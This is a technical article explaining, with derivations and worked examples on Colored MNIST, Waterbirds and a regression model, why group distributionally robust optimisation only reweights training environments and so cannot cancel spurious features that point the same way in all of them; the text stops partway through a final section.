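# Why distributionally robust training fails when spurious correlations are large in every training environment

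## What worst-case training over environments is meant to do

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a predictor on data divided into several groups. It minimises the loss on whichever group the predictor handles worst, rather than the average loss over all the data, as ordinary training does. Researchers use it mostly to keep predictors from relying on spurious correlations, which help prediction in the training data but fail elsewhere.

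The usual example is a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues imagine a neural network trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pasture and most camels in desert. It does well on those photographs but fails on easy pictures of cows on a sandy beach, because it learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. The example goes back to *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona studied wildlife images from twenty camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) and found that recognition algorithms did poorly in new locations.

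Minimizing average loss can lead a model to classify animals by their background. Suppose that 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A classifier that uses only the ground is then wrong only on the 10% of photographs with unusual backgrounds, which add little to the average loss. Grass is also easier to detect than the outline of a cow, and Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a network with more parameters than examples tends to learn the simpler pattern.

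Arjovsky (2021) notes in his thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, that with unlimited photographs, even average-loss training would produce a model that relies on a cow's shape rather than the background, because only shape predicts the label perfectly. The cow problem is therefore partly a shortage of data. The problem is harder when the misleading feature is the best predictor throughout the training data, because more data of the same kind doesn't help.

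### Environments, groups and the training objective

An environment is a set of data collected under the same conditions, such as data from one hospital, country or camera. Each environment $e$ has its own distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. In the cow example, the environments could be two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in one and 90% in the other.

A spurious feature is an input feature whose relation to the label changes between environments and may vanish or reverse in new ones. The green background is spurious, unlike the animal's shape. An invariant predictor uses only features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) requires the distribution of the label, given the invariant features, to be identical across environments. It also warns that differences between the available environments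 may not expose every spurious direction, so a feature can look stable in the training data and still be spurious.

The risk of a predictor $f$ on an environment is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\big]$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard method. It minimises the average loss over all the training data, which amounts to

$$\min_f \sum_e \pi_e R^e(f),$$

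where $\pi_e$ is the share of the data that comes from environment $e$. Group DRO replaces the average with a maximum:

$$\min_f \max_g R^g(f)$$

Here $g$ indexes groups, where a group is any subset of the training data that the method weights as a unit. A group may be a whole environment or a combination of label and attribute, such as "cow on sand", which can occur in several environments. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) distinguishes environments from groups for this reason, and notes that group labels are usually harder to get. A hospital knows which scans are its own, but to group scans by a spurious attribute, someone has to identify the attribute and record it for every scan.

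Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, arrive at this objective from a set of test distributions that the predictor might face. Their set contains every mixture of the training groups, a mixture being a weighted average with non-negative weights that sum to one. Since an average can never exceed the largest number in it, the worst mixture always puts everything on a single group, and the maximum over mixtures equals the maximum over groups. The objective therefore has a second form:

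$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g R^g(f), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1$$

The environment weight $q_g$ is the share of the training objective that group DRO gives to one environment or group. Only these shares vary. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) points out that the method treats the distribution within each group as fixed, so it offers no protection if the waterbirds or cows within a group come to look different.

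Some versions subtract a constant $r_e$, called a baseline, from each environment's risk and minimise $\max_e \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big)$. Without a baseline, an environment with noisy labels can dominate the maximum just because its loss is high under any predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues cite the variance of the label in each environment as one choice of baseline. Another natural choice is the lowest risk that any predictor could achieve in that environment, which makes the difference the predictor's regret.

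### How the algorithm moves the weights

Solving the problem directly would mean finding the worst group again after every change to the predictor. Sagawa and colleagues instead adjust the predictor's parameters $\theta$ and the environment weights $q$ together, in small steps:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Measure the loss $\ell$ of the current predictor on that example.
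3. Multiply the group's weight by an exponential of the loss: $q_g \leftarrow q_g \exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Take a gradient step on the parameters, scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

In practice, the updates use small batches of examples instead of single ones. In a made-up example, two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 2.0 and 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. One update of each group multiplies the weights by 1.22 and 1.02, which after normalisation gives 0.54 and 0.46. If the losses stayed constant for ten rounds, the weights would reach 0.86 and 0.14. But the gradient steps lower the loss of the heavily weighted group, often while raising the other group's loss, and the weights settle once the groups that still carry weight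 have equal losses.

An earlier algorithm for the same objective jumped to the worst group at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that their gradual version converges when the loss is convex, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps. It takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. It requires a group label for every training example, but not at test time. If a large network fits every training example perfectly, all the losses are close to zero and the group weights have almost no effect, so they combine the method with strong regularisation or stop training early.

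### Two goals that share a formula

"Robust" can mean that a predictor does well on the worst group in its training data, or that it does well in an environment that contributed no training data. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets in which training and test data differ, treats these as separate problems.

They call it subpopulation shift when every test environment already appears in training and only the proportions change. For instance, a classifier of toxic online comments should work for each demographic group in its data, including the small ones. The aim is to minimise the largest error over those groups. They call it domain generalisation when the training and test environments do not overlap, as when a tumour detector is trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and then used at another. Here they typically measure the average error on the test data.

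Arjovsky and colleagues set a stricter target for unseen environments:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains every environment that could arise, including those in which a correlation from the training data has reversed. The goal is to minimise the maximum risk over this set, whereas group DRO minimises the maximum risk over only the training environments. Arjovsky therefore distinguishes distributional robustness, which is a goal, from robust optimisation, which is one method of pursuing it. Minimising the worst training risk is reasonable to try when only the training environments are available, but he writes that "robustness at training time does not in general imply robustness at test time."

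The usual measure of success inherits the ambiguity. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over a fixed list of groups, or in the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(h) = \min_{g} \Pr\nolimits_g\,[h(X) = Y].$$

Koh and colleagues give an example from satellite images, where a model identifies land use correctly in 55.3% of the images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, the worst region. Both continents are in the training data, so raising the 32.8% would be progress on the worst training group, but it would not measure how well the model does on a continent missing from training. The test images also come from later years than the training images, so the dataset combines the problem of poor accuracy on some training groups with the problem of new environments, as many real applications probably do.

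### Waterbirds and Colored MNIST

Researchers in this area repeatedly use two artificial datasets, which correspond roughly to the two goals. Wang and colleagues were still using both in August 2026 to test a new method.

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Each pairing of bird and background forms a group, and two of the four groups contradict the background cue. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images, and the proportions imply that there are about 180 landbirds on water. A classifier that uses only the background gets 95% of the training images right but every image in these two groups wrong. In the validation and test sets, each kind of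 bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so accuracy on the rare groups can be measured more reliably. Because all four groups occur in training, Waterbirds tests performance on the worst training group, not on an unseen environment.

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled each image 0 if its digit was from 0 to 4 and 1 if it was from 5 to 9. They then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured each image red or green so that the colour agreed with the possibly flipped label at a rate that depended on the environment.

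| Environment | Accuracy using colour alone | Accuracy using the digit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training, first | 80% | 75% |
| Training, second | 90% | 75% |
| Test | 10% | 75% |

Because of the label noise, colour is the better predictor in both training environments however much data there is, which rules out the solution that remained possible in the cow example. Training on the average loss therefore favours colour, and the ERM network of Arjovsky and colleagues classified 87.4% of the training images correctly but only 17.1% of the test images. Training on the worst environment instead of the average still favours colour, because the colour rule's worst error rate in training is 20% and the digit rule's is 25%.

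Waterbirds contains groups in which the background suggests the wrong label, and group DRO can move weight onto them. Colored MNIST has no such group if each of its two environments counts as one group. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the hope behind group DRO is that a spurious correlation will "ideally" be absent from some of the distributions the method considers. Waterbirds satisfies that condition by construction. Koh and colleagues caution that such artificial datasets are useful for clean analysis, but that robustness to their shifts may not carry over to the shifts in real deployments.

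### Two meanings of "weight"

"Weight" has two meanings in the literature. In the algorithm above, it means the environment weight $q_g$. But when Arjovsky and colleagues write that robust training yields a predictor "with a large weight on $X_2$", they mean the coefficient on the input feature $X_2$ in a linear predictor. A clearer name for this is the feature coefficient, which is how strongly the learned predictor relies on one feature. When Arjovsky writes in his thesis that robust methods "associate large weights averaging the correlations", he could mean either quantity, but he more likely means the feature coefficient because he uses "weight" for the coefficient on $X_2$ a few lines earlier.

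Giving an environment more weight can lower or raise the predictor's coefficient on a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, more weight on the 56 waterbirds on land pushes the predictor to rely less on the background, but in Colored MNIST, shifting weight from the 80% environment to the 90% environment makes it rely even more on colour. Group DRO can therefore fail because the coefficient on the spurious feature stays large under every choice of environment weights, because it puts the weight on an unhelpful environment when a better choice was available, or for both reasons.

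Arjovsky and colleagues argued in 2019, and Arjovsky repeated in his thesis, that group DRO can only reweight the environments it receives, so its solution corresponds to training on some mixture of them. A correlation that is strong and points the same way in every training environment will normally be strong in their mixtures too, so the predictor still relies on it. Group DRO may even concentrate its weight on the environment where that correlation is strongest.

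## Calculating whether the training environments can cancel a spurious feature

The claim that group DRO can only reweight its training environments has an exact form. It often lets someone work out what the method will learn before training anything. Arjovsky and colleagues state it for the worst-environment objective with baselines, $\max_e \big(R^e(f) - r_e\big)$. Suppose that $f^*$ minimises this objective, that the risks are differentiable, and that the problem meets a technical requirement called constraint qualification. Then there are numbers $\lambda_e \ge 0$ for which

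$$\nabla_f \sum_e \lambda_e R^e(f^*) = 0.$$

This makes $f^*$ a stationary point of a weighted sum of the environment risks, meaning that the sum's gradient is zero there. If the risks are convex, every stationary point is a minimum, so ordinary training on suitably reweighted data could have found $f^*$.

### Why the solution belongs to a mixture

The proof replaces the maximum with a ceiling. Minimising the largest of several numbers amounts to lowering a ceiling $M$ as far as possible while every number still fits under it:

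$$\min_{f,\,M}\; M \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^e(f) - r_e \le M \;\text{ for every } e$$

The Lagrangian adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda_e \ge 0$:

$$L = M + \sum_e \lambda_e \big(R^e(f) - r_e - M\big)$$

The derivatives of $L$ must be zero at the solution. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives the equation in the proposition, which does not contain the baselines because they are constants. The derivative with respect to $M$ is $1 - \sum_e \lambda_e$, so the multipliers sum to one and are the proportions of a mixture. A multiplier can be positive only if its constraint is tight, so only environments that tie for the largest risk after subtracting the baselines have positive weight in the mixture.

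Krueger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* that risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted average of environment risks equals the risk on data that mixes the environments in the same proportions. In his thesis, Arjovsky concludes that "methods based on robust optimization interpolate between training environments." If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another, mixing them can produce any rate from 80% to 90%, but not 50%.

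Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, made the result more precise. Their version requires only that the risks be differentiable at the solution, and it covers local minima, which are usually the best that neural network training can find. They also extend it to infinitely many training distributions under a technical condition. The solution is then a stationary point for some limit of mixtures, so even infinitely many environments do not help if they are all of the same kind.

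They also prove a converse. If a predictor minimises the risk on some mixture of the training environments, and each environment's baseline is set to that predictor's risk there, then all its adjusted risks are zero. A better solution to the worst-case problem would have to lower the risk in every environment, but that would also lower the mixture's risk, which is already at its minimum. So with the right baselines group DRO can reach the solution for any mixture of the training environments, including the ERM solution, but it is still limited to solutions for such mixtures.

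Neural networks complicate this because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Arjovsky and colleagues describe robust learning as equivalent to minimising a weighted average of training errors, but their proposition does not prove this much. Słowik and Bottou give a counterexample with two risk curves, one rising and one falling, that cross where both bend downwards. The crossing point minimises the larger risk but is a local maximum of the average of the two. They think this is unlikely in large networks, where the loss is almost flat in most directions around the path that training takes. They also show that algorithms that gradually adjust the weights in the average, as the usual group DRO algorithm does, would not find such a solution. They see no substantial difference in practice between running such an algorithm and minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture.

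### Which mixture group DRO solves

The proposition says that some mixture exists but not which one. For convex risks there is an answer, because the order of minimising and maximising can be swapped:

$$\min_f \max_q \sum_e q_e R^e(f) \;=\; \max_q \min_f \sum_e q_e R^e(f)$$

The right-hand side is the lowest risk that any predictor can achieve on a mixture $q$, maximised over all mixtures. Group DRO therefore learns the best predictor for the hardest mixture of its training environments, the one where this lowest achievable risk is highest. If several predictors are equally good on that mixture, only those that keep the risk low enough in the other environments solve the worst-case problem. With baselines, the quantity to maximise is the lowest achievable risk minus the weighted average of the baselines.

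A feature that helps predict the label makes a mixture of environments easier. If the environments differ only in how strongly a spurious feature correlates with the label, the hardest mixture is the one where that feature is least informative. Group DRO works against spurious correlations by moving towards that mixture. Its success depends on how uninformative the feature can become in the available mixtures.

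Reweighting can help a lot when different groups need different predictors. Słowik and Bottou give an example with a majority and a minority whose classes have different boundaries. A linear classifier trained on the average loss gets 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right, while one trained with group DRO gets 83% and 82%. Group DRO can find a compromise here because the two groups shift the boundary in different directions. When all the environments shift it in the same direction, every compromise between them does too.

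### Colored MNIST on paper

For Colored MNIST, we can calculate by hand whether the training environments can cancel the spurious feature, colour. The calculation below is not from any of the papers. It treats each image as two binary features, the colour and the class of the digit's shape, and assumes that the predictor reads both perfectly. It also assumes that the two labels are equally common and that the two training environments are the same size.

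The shape agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, and the colour 80% or 90% of the time in training. In a mixture that gives the 90% environment a weight $q$, the colour agrees with a frequency of

$$a = 0.8\,(1-q) + 0.9\,q,$$

which lies between 80% and 90% whatever the weight.

A predictor that sees both clues must choose between them only when they disagree. The odds that the colour alone is right are $a/(1-a)$, which is 4 in the 80% environment and 9 in the 90% environment. The odds for the shape alone are $0.75/0.25 = 3$. Because the two clues err independently given the label, the predictor can compare these odds directly, and the colour's odds are higher in every mixture. The most accurate classifier therefore follows the colour alone, even though it could also use the shape.

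Group DRO also selects the colour rule, because its worst training error is 20%, compared with 25% for the shape rule. It puts all the weight on the environment where colour is 80% accurate, since the colour rule makes more mistakes there. These are the best available weights, but colour is still more accurate in that environment than shape, which is 75% accurate, so the reweighting does not change any decisions.

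Networks usually minimise the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that they give to the correct label, rather than the error rate. With this loss the result is less all-or-nothing. Let $c$ be $+1$ if the colour points to label 1 and $-1$ if it points to label 0, and let $s$ be the same for the shape. The best predictor for a mixture with agreement $a$ has log-odds of

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid c,s)}{P(Y=0 \mid c,s)} = c\,\log\frac{a}{1-a} + s\,\log 3.$$

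The feature coefficient of colour is the number multiplying $c$. With natural logarithms, it is 1.39 at 80% agreement and 2.20 at 90%, while the coefficient of shape is 1.10 throughout. ERM trains on the equal mixture, which has 85% agreement, and learns a colour coefficient of 1.73. The lowest achievable log loss is 0.42 in the 80% environment and 0.28 in the 90% one. The 80% environment alone is therefore the hardest mixture, so group DRO learns a colour coefficient of 1.39.

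Group DRO therefore reduces the reliance on colour by about a fifth. In the test environment, its log loss is 1.17, compared with 1.38 for ERM. Both are much worse than the 0.69 a predictor would get by giving every label a probability of 50%, or the 0.56 it would get by using only the shape. Accuracy does not improve, because the colour coefficient is still larger than the shape coefficient.

### Adding a third environment

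Adding a third environment in which the colour is less reliable changes the result. This table shows what group DRO would learn from all three environments, with the log loss and the same assumptions.

| Colour agreement in the third environment | Colour agreement in the hardest mixture | Colour coefficient | Test accuracy | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No third environment | 80% | 1.39 | 10% | 1.17 |
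| 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 75% | 0.89 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.41 | 75% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 30% | 50% | 0 | 75% | 0.56 |

At 60% agreement, the colour rule would be wrong on 40% of the images in the new environment, so its worst error is now larger than the shape rule's. Group DRO puts all the weight on this environment and learns a predictor that always chooses the label suggested by the shape. But the colour still affects its confidence, which is 82% when the colour agrees with the shape and 67% when it disagrees. In the test environment, where the colour is usually misleading, the predictor is usually more confident when it is wrong than when it is right. It gets 75% of the images right, yet its log loss of 0.70 is slightly worse than that of a constant 50% guess. That may not matter to someone who needs only a yes or no, but it does to someone who acts on the probabilities, such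 as a doctor deciding which patients to examine first.

If these three environments are equally large, the colour agrees with the label in 76.7% of the combined data and the shape in 75%. ERM therefore still follows the colour and gets 10% accuracy on the test, while worst-case training gets 75%.

When the third environment has 50% agreement, the colour carries no information there, and group DRO drops it completely. Apart from small-sample error, the amount of data from that environment doesn't affect this result, but it does affect ERM. With three environments of equal size, the average agreement is 73.3%, so ERM would follow the shape. If the 50% environment supplied only a tenth of the data and the other two split the rest equally, the average would be 81.5% and ERM would follow the colour.

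Below 50% agreement, the colour is informative again, but the correlation is reversed. Group DRO does not put all its weight on a 30% environment, because a predictor trained there alone would learn the reversed rule and do badly in the other two. The hardest mixture has 50% agreement. Weights of 0.6 on the 30% environment and 0.4 on the 80% environment produce this mixture, as do weights of two-thirds on the 30% environment and one-third on the 90% environment. All weightings that produce it give the same predictor, which ignores the colour and has a log loss of 0.56 in every environment.

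### A test for cancellation

When the risks are convex, group DRO's solution is always the best predictor for some mixture of the training environments. It can therefore ignore the spurious feature only if one of these mixtures has a best predictor that ignores it. In Colored MNIST, that means a mixture in which colour and label are uncorrelated. If no such mixture exists, changing the baselines, the step size or the number of training steps cannot create one. Stopping early might prevent the model from learning the feature, but it might do the same with ERM.

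If such a mixture does exist, group DRO still has to choose it. One extra condition guarantees this. Let $f_0$ be the best predictor for the cancelling mixture $q^0$, and suppose that it has the same risk in every training environment. Then

$$\max_e R^e(f_0) = \sum_e q^0_e R^e(f_0) = \min_f \sum_e q^0_e R^e(f) \le \min_f \max_e R^e(f).$$

The first step holds because the risks are equal, the second because $f_0$ is best for $q^0$, and the last because an average never exceeds a maximum. No predictor can have a lower worst-case risk than $f_0$, so $f_0$ solves the group DRO problem. In Colored MNIST, the shape rule meets the equal-risk condition because the label noise is 25% in every environment. If one environment had noisier labels, group DRO could weight the environments differently from the cancelling mixture, unless the baselines corrected for the extra noise.

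For a single feature like colour, the test comes down to having training environments on both sides of zero correlation, or one exactly at zero. An example by Krueger and colleagues has the same structure without any spurious feature. A model must guess which of two kinds of input it has received, and mistakes on the two kinds cost $u$ and $v$. It answers with the first kind with probability $p$, and the share $q$ of inputs of the second kind varies between environments. Its risk is

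$$R_q(p) = (1-p)(1-q)\,u + p\,q\,v.$$

At $p = u/(u+v)$, the risk is the same for every $q$, so this is the safest answer for unknown environments. Worst-case training on two environments gives this answer if $q$ is below $u/(u+v)$ in one and above it in the other. If $q$ is on the same side in both, the same extreme answer (always one kind or always the other) is best in both, so worst-case training gives that answer instead.

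If there are several spurious features, a single mixture of the environments has to cancel all of them. Suppose colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 30% in the second, while stroke thickness agrees 30% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. Colour cancels when the first environment has a weight of one-third, and thickness cancels when it has a weight of two-thirds, so no mixture cancels both, even though each feature's correlation with the label reverses between the environments. In an equal mixture, each feature still agrees with the label 60% of the time.

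Comparing correlations within each environment can also mislead when label frequencies differ between environments. In a made-up version of the cow problem, 80% of the animals photographed in one country are cows, and 30% of the cows and 10% of the camels there stand on grass. In a second country, 20% are cows, and 90% of the cows and 70% of the camels stand on grass. Cows stand on grass more often than camels do in each country. But in an equal mixture of the two, only 42% of the animals on grass are cows, compared with 58% of those on sand, because the country with more cows also has less grass. A predictor that sees only the ground, trained with group DRO and the log loss, would learn from this mixture that grass is slight evidence for a camel, although the opposite is true in each country. This problem does not arise in Colored MNIST, where both labels and both colours are about equally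 common in each environment, so mixing the environments averages their agreement rates.

Applying the test to predictors is therefore safer than applying it to raw correlations, which also don't reflect how the spurious feature combines with the others. With two environments, one can train eleven ordinary models, giving the first environment a weight of 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%. For each model, one records the risk on held-out data mixed in the same proportions and how much the predictions change when only the suspected feature changes. If they change substantially, and in the same direction, in all eleven models, group DRO is unlikely to remove the feature. If the effect disappears in some mixture, one can check whether that mixture also has the highest risk. This procedure works only if someone has already identified the suspected feature and can alter it, which is easy with the colour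 of a digit.

### What a trained network does

Krueger and colleagues tried worst-environment training, which they called "risk interpolation", on the actual Colored MNIST images. Their comparison uses ERM figures from Arjovsky and colleagues, shown here next to the calculation for the colour rule.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule, on paper | 85% | 10% |
| ERM network | 87.4% ± 0.2 | 17.1% ± 0.6 |
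| Risk interpolation network | 88.9% ± 0.3 | 22.3% ± 4.6 |

The main prediction holds, since risk interpolation still does far worse than chance on the reversed colours. Its 5.2-point improvement over ERM is only slightly larger than its reported spread. Arjovsky and colleagues found that a network trained on greyscale versions of the images reached 73.0% accuracy in the test environment, so the network could have learned the shapes.

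Krueger and colleagues took their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and the length of training) from Arjovsky and colleagues and changed only the training objective. These settings may not be the best ones for risk interpolation. In a note to their table, they also report that some results came from tuning on the test set, which is not possible when the new environment is unknown. Such tuning usually makes a method look better than it is, so it is unlikely to explain a result as low as 22.3%.

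Both networks differ from the pen-and-paper calculation in two ways. First, their training accuracy exceeds 85%. A network using only colour and shape cannot do that, so both must have memorised some training images along with their randomly flipped labels. Krueger and colleagues treat a rise above 85% as a clear sign of memorisation in their own training runs.

Second, they do better than 10% in the test environment. If a network followed the shape in a fraction $m$ of the cases where the clues disagree, and the colour otherwise, its test accuracy would be $0.10 + 0.65m$. By this rough estimate, the ERM network follows the shape in about 11% of disagreements and the risk interpolation network in about 19%. Memorisation may be part of the reason. To fit a training image whose colour is misleading, a network has to respond to something other than colour, and part of that is the digit's shape.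 Consistent with this, Krueger and colleagues found that accuracy reached about 85% in training and 15% on the test within a few passes through the data, but accuracy on greyscale images kept improving afterwards. The smaller colour coefficient under group DRO would also make a network follow the shape more often. This fits the direction of the difference, though a spread of 4.6 points is too large to establish that difference.

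Memorisation can also hide the effect of group DRO by making all the training losses small. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. With standard regularisation, the ERM and group DRO networks fitted nearly all the training images, and both had a worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, worst-group accuracy was 37.8% for ERM and 86.7% for group DRO. The training groups included blond men, who are exceptions to the correlation, so group DRO could use a mixture of groups that weakened it once the losses differed. In Colored MNIST, no mixture of the two training environments favours the shape, so stronger regularisation would bring the network closer to the colour rule.

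In a separate experiment on coloured digits, Krueger and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong penalties on differences between the environments' risks. As the penalty grew, the networks relied less on colour and performed more evenly across environments, including those with reversed colours. But the worst-case training risk was lowest at an intermediate penalty, and relying more on shape beyond that point raised the training risks. The calculation on paper leads to the same conclusion. A predictor that uses only shape has a log loss of 0.56 in both training environments, while the group DRO solution has 0.42 in one and 0.31 in the other. Choosing between the two by worst training risk would therefore select the group DRO solution, which fails on the test.

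## Predicting which environment gets the weight

In Colored MNIST, group DRO puts its weight on the environment where colour is least reliable, so it relies on colour somewhat less than ERM does. When the weight goes to the environment where the spurious correlation is strongest, as in a small regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, group DRO relies on the spurious feature more than ERM does.

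### A regression example

The example has a numerical label $Y$ and two features. $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. One could think of $X_1$ as a risk factor, $Y$ as the severity of an illness and $X_2$ as a symptom. In formulas,

$$X_1 \sim N(0,s), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,s), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1),$$

where $N(0,v)$ stands for independent normal noise with mean zero and variance $v$. The two training environments differ only in $s$, which is 10 in one and 20 in the other.

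The spurious feature $X_2$ is a slightly noisy copy of the label $Y$. Its correlation with $Y$ is 0.976 at $s=10$ and 0.988 at $s=20$, while the correlation of $X_1$ with $Y$ is only 0.707 in both environments. But a drug that suppresses the symptom would break the relation between $X_2$ and $Y$ without changing how well $X_1$ predicts $Y$.

Take a linear predictor $a_1X_1 + a_2X_2$ with feature coefficients $a_1$ and $a_2$. Its error is

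$$Y - a_1X_1 - a_2X_2 = (1-a_1-a_2)\,X_1 + (1-a_2)\,N_Y - a_2\,N_2,$$

where $N_Y$ and $N_2$ are the noise in $Y$ and in $X_2$. The three parts are independent, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$R_s(a_1,a_2) = (1-a_1-a_2)^2 s + (1-a_2)^2 s + a_2^2$$

Choosing $a_1 = 1-a_2$ removes the first term, and setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives

$$a_2 = \frac{s}{s+1}.$$

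The lowest achievable risk is also $s/(s+1)$. For a fixed predictor, the risk is linear in $s$, so the same formula gives the best predictor for a mixture, with $s$ replaced by its mean over the mixture. Mixtures of the two environments have means between 10 and 20, so their $X_2$ coefficients lie between 0.909 and 0.952.

Arjovsky and colleagues give the coefficients for single environments. The results below for different training objectives are not in their paper but follow from the formula. When the environments are equally large, the mean $s$ is 15 and ERM learns a coefficient of 0.938. An environment's risk never falls as $s$ grows, whatever the coefficients are, so the environment with $s=20$ is always the worst. Group DRO therefore gives it all the weight and learns a coefficient of 0.952, the highest that any mixture of the environments can produce.

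A larger $s$ leaves more of the label unexplained by $X_1$, which raises the risk. It also makes the fixed noise in $X_2$ smaller relative to the label, which strengthens the spurious correlation. Group DRO shifts weight to the environment with the higher risk, which here also has the stronger spurious correlation.

### How the baseline moves the weight

Subtracting a baseline from each risk can reverse this choice. The variance of the label is $2s$ here. With this as the baseline and $a_1 = 1-a_2$, the adjusted risk is

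$$R_s - 2s = a_2^2 - s\,\big[2-(1-a_2)^2\big].$$

The bracket is positive for any $a_2$ between 0 and 1, so the adjusted risk falls as $s$ grows. The environment with $s=10$ now has the highest adjusted risk and gets all the weight.

If the baseline is the lowest achievable risk, the adjusted risk is the regret, which simplifies to

$$(s+1)\left(a_2 - \frac{s}{s+1}\right)^2.$$

Each environment has zero regret at its own best coefficient. The larger of the two regrets is smallest where their curves cross, at a coefficient of 0.934. This coefficient is best for a mixture with 58% of its weight on $s=10$ and 42% on $s=20$.

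The table also shows the results of adding a third environment with $s=0.1$, where $X_2$ is mostly noise and its correlation with the label is only 0.41.

| Objective | $X_2$ coefficient, $s=10$ and $20$ | $X_2$ coefficient with $s=0.1$ added | Weights with $s=0.1$ added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.938 | 0.909 | Equal |
| Group DRO, no baseline | 0.952 | 0.952 | All on $s=20$ |
| Group DRO, label variance as baseline | 0.909 | 0.091 | All on $s=0.1$ |
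| Largest regret | 0.934 | 0.79 | 81% on $s=0.1$, 19% on $s=20$ |

The new environment is the most useful one for unlearning $X_2$, but group DRO without a baseline gives it no weight because its risk is low. With the label variance as the baseline, group DRO puts all the weight on it. The data and the model are the same in both cases, so the choice of baseline alone changes the coefficient by a factor of ten. Słowik and Bottou call setting these baseline constants "both difficult and application specific", and remark that much of the original problem lies in choosing them.

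No choice of baseline brings the coefficient to zero. The formula $s/(s+1)$ is positive for every positive $s$, and at $s=0$ the label would be constant. So if someone replaces $X_2$ with a constant $c$, the risk becomes

$$(1-a_1)^2 s + s + a_2^2c^2,$$

which grows without limit in $c$ unless $a_2$ is exactly zero. Arjovsky and colleagues consider a test environment with $c = 10^6$. The invariant predictor, with $a_1=1$ and $a_2=0$, has a risk of only $s$ there. But its risk is also $s$ in training, so 10 and 20, whereas the other predictors have training risks of about 1. No comparison of training risks would favour it.

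Coefficients of 0.952 and 0.091 both give unbounded risk in the worst conceivable environment, but their risks differ under a moderate shift. If $X_2$ rises by 10 in an environment with $s=20$, the risk is 91.7 with a coefficient of 0.952, 17.4 with a coefficient of 0.091, and 20 with the invariant predictor. A good baseline can therefore help even though it does not remove the spurious feature.

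### When a feature's effect changes sign

The label variance comes from *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2015), which studies linear regression on groups with different coefficients. Its method maximises the explained variance in the worst group, where explained variance is the label variance minus the squared error. If the inputs have the same distribution in every group, the solution is the weighted average of the groups' true coefficient vectors that is closest to zero, in a distance that accounts for the correlations between inputs. *Magging* (2014) writes the solution directly as a weighted average of the groups' separately fitted coefficient vectors.

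Adding a group therefore either leaves the solution unchanged or moves it closer to zero. In one example, the first feature has a coefficient of 1 in every group, and the second feature's coefficient varies from −4 to 6. Maximizing worst-case explained variance keeps the first feature and gives the second a coefficient of exactly zero.

Group DRO without a baseline would give the second feature a coefficient of 1, halfway between −4 and 6. Ignoring the feature raises the risk by 36 at one extreme and by 16 at the other, so worst-case training moves the coefficient towards the larger effect. In Colored MNIST, a reversed correlation is enough to cancel a feature because the shape rule has the same risk in every environment. In regression, it cancels the feature only if the two extremes are equally large or the baseline corrects for the difference. Meinshausen and Bühlmann note that, without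 a baseline, a small additional group can drastically change the solution.

They warn against using an existing model's risks as baselines. If that model's coefficients are a weighted average of the groups' coefficients, as the ERM model's are in their setting, no other predictor can improve on it in every group, so training with those baselines returns that same model.

### Why classification usually goes the other way

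In Colored MNIST, the labels are equally noisy in both training environments, and a binary label has no scale that could inflate the loss, so only the reliability of the colour can make one environment harder than the other.

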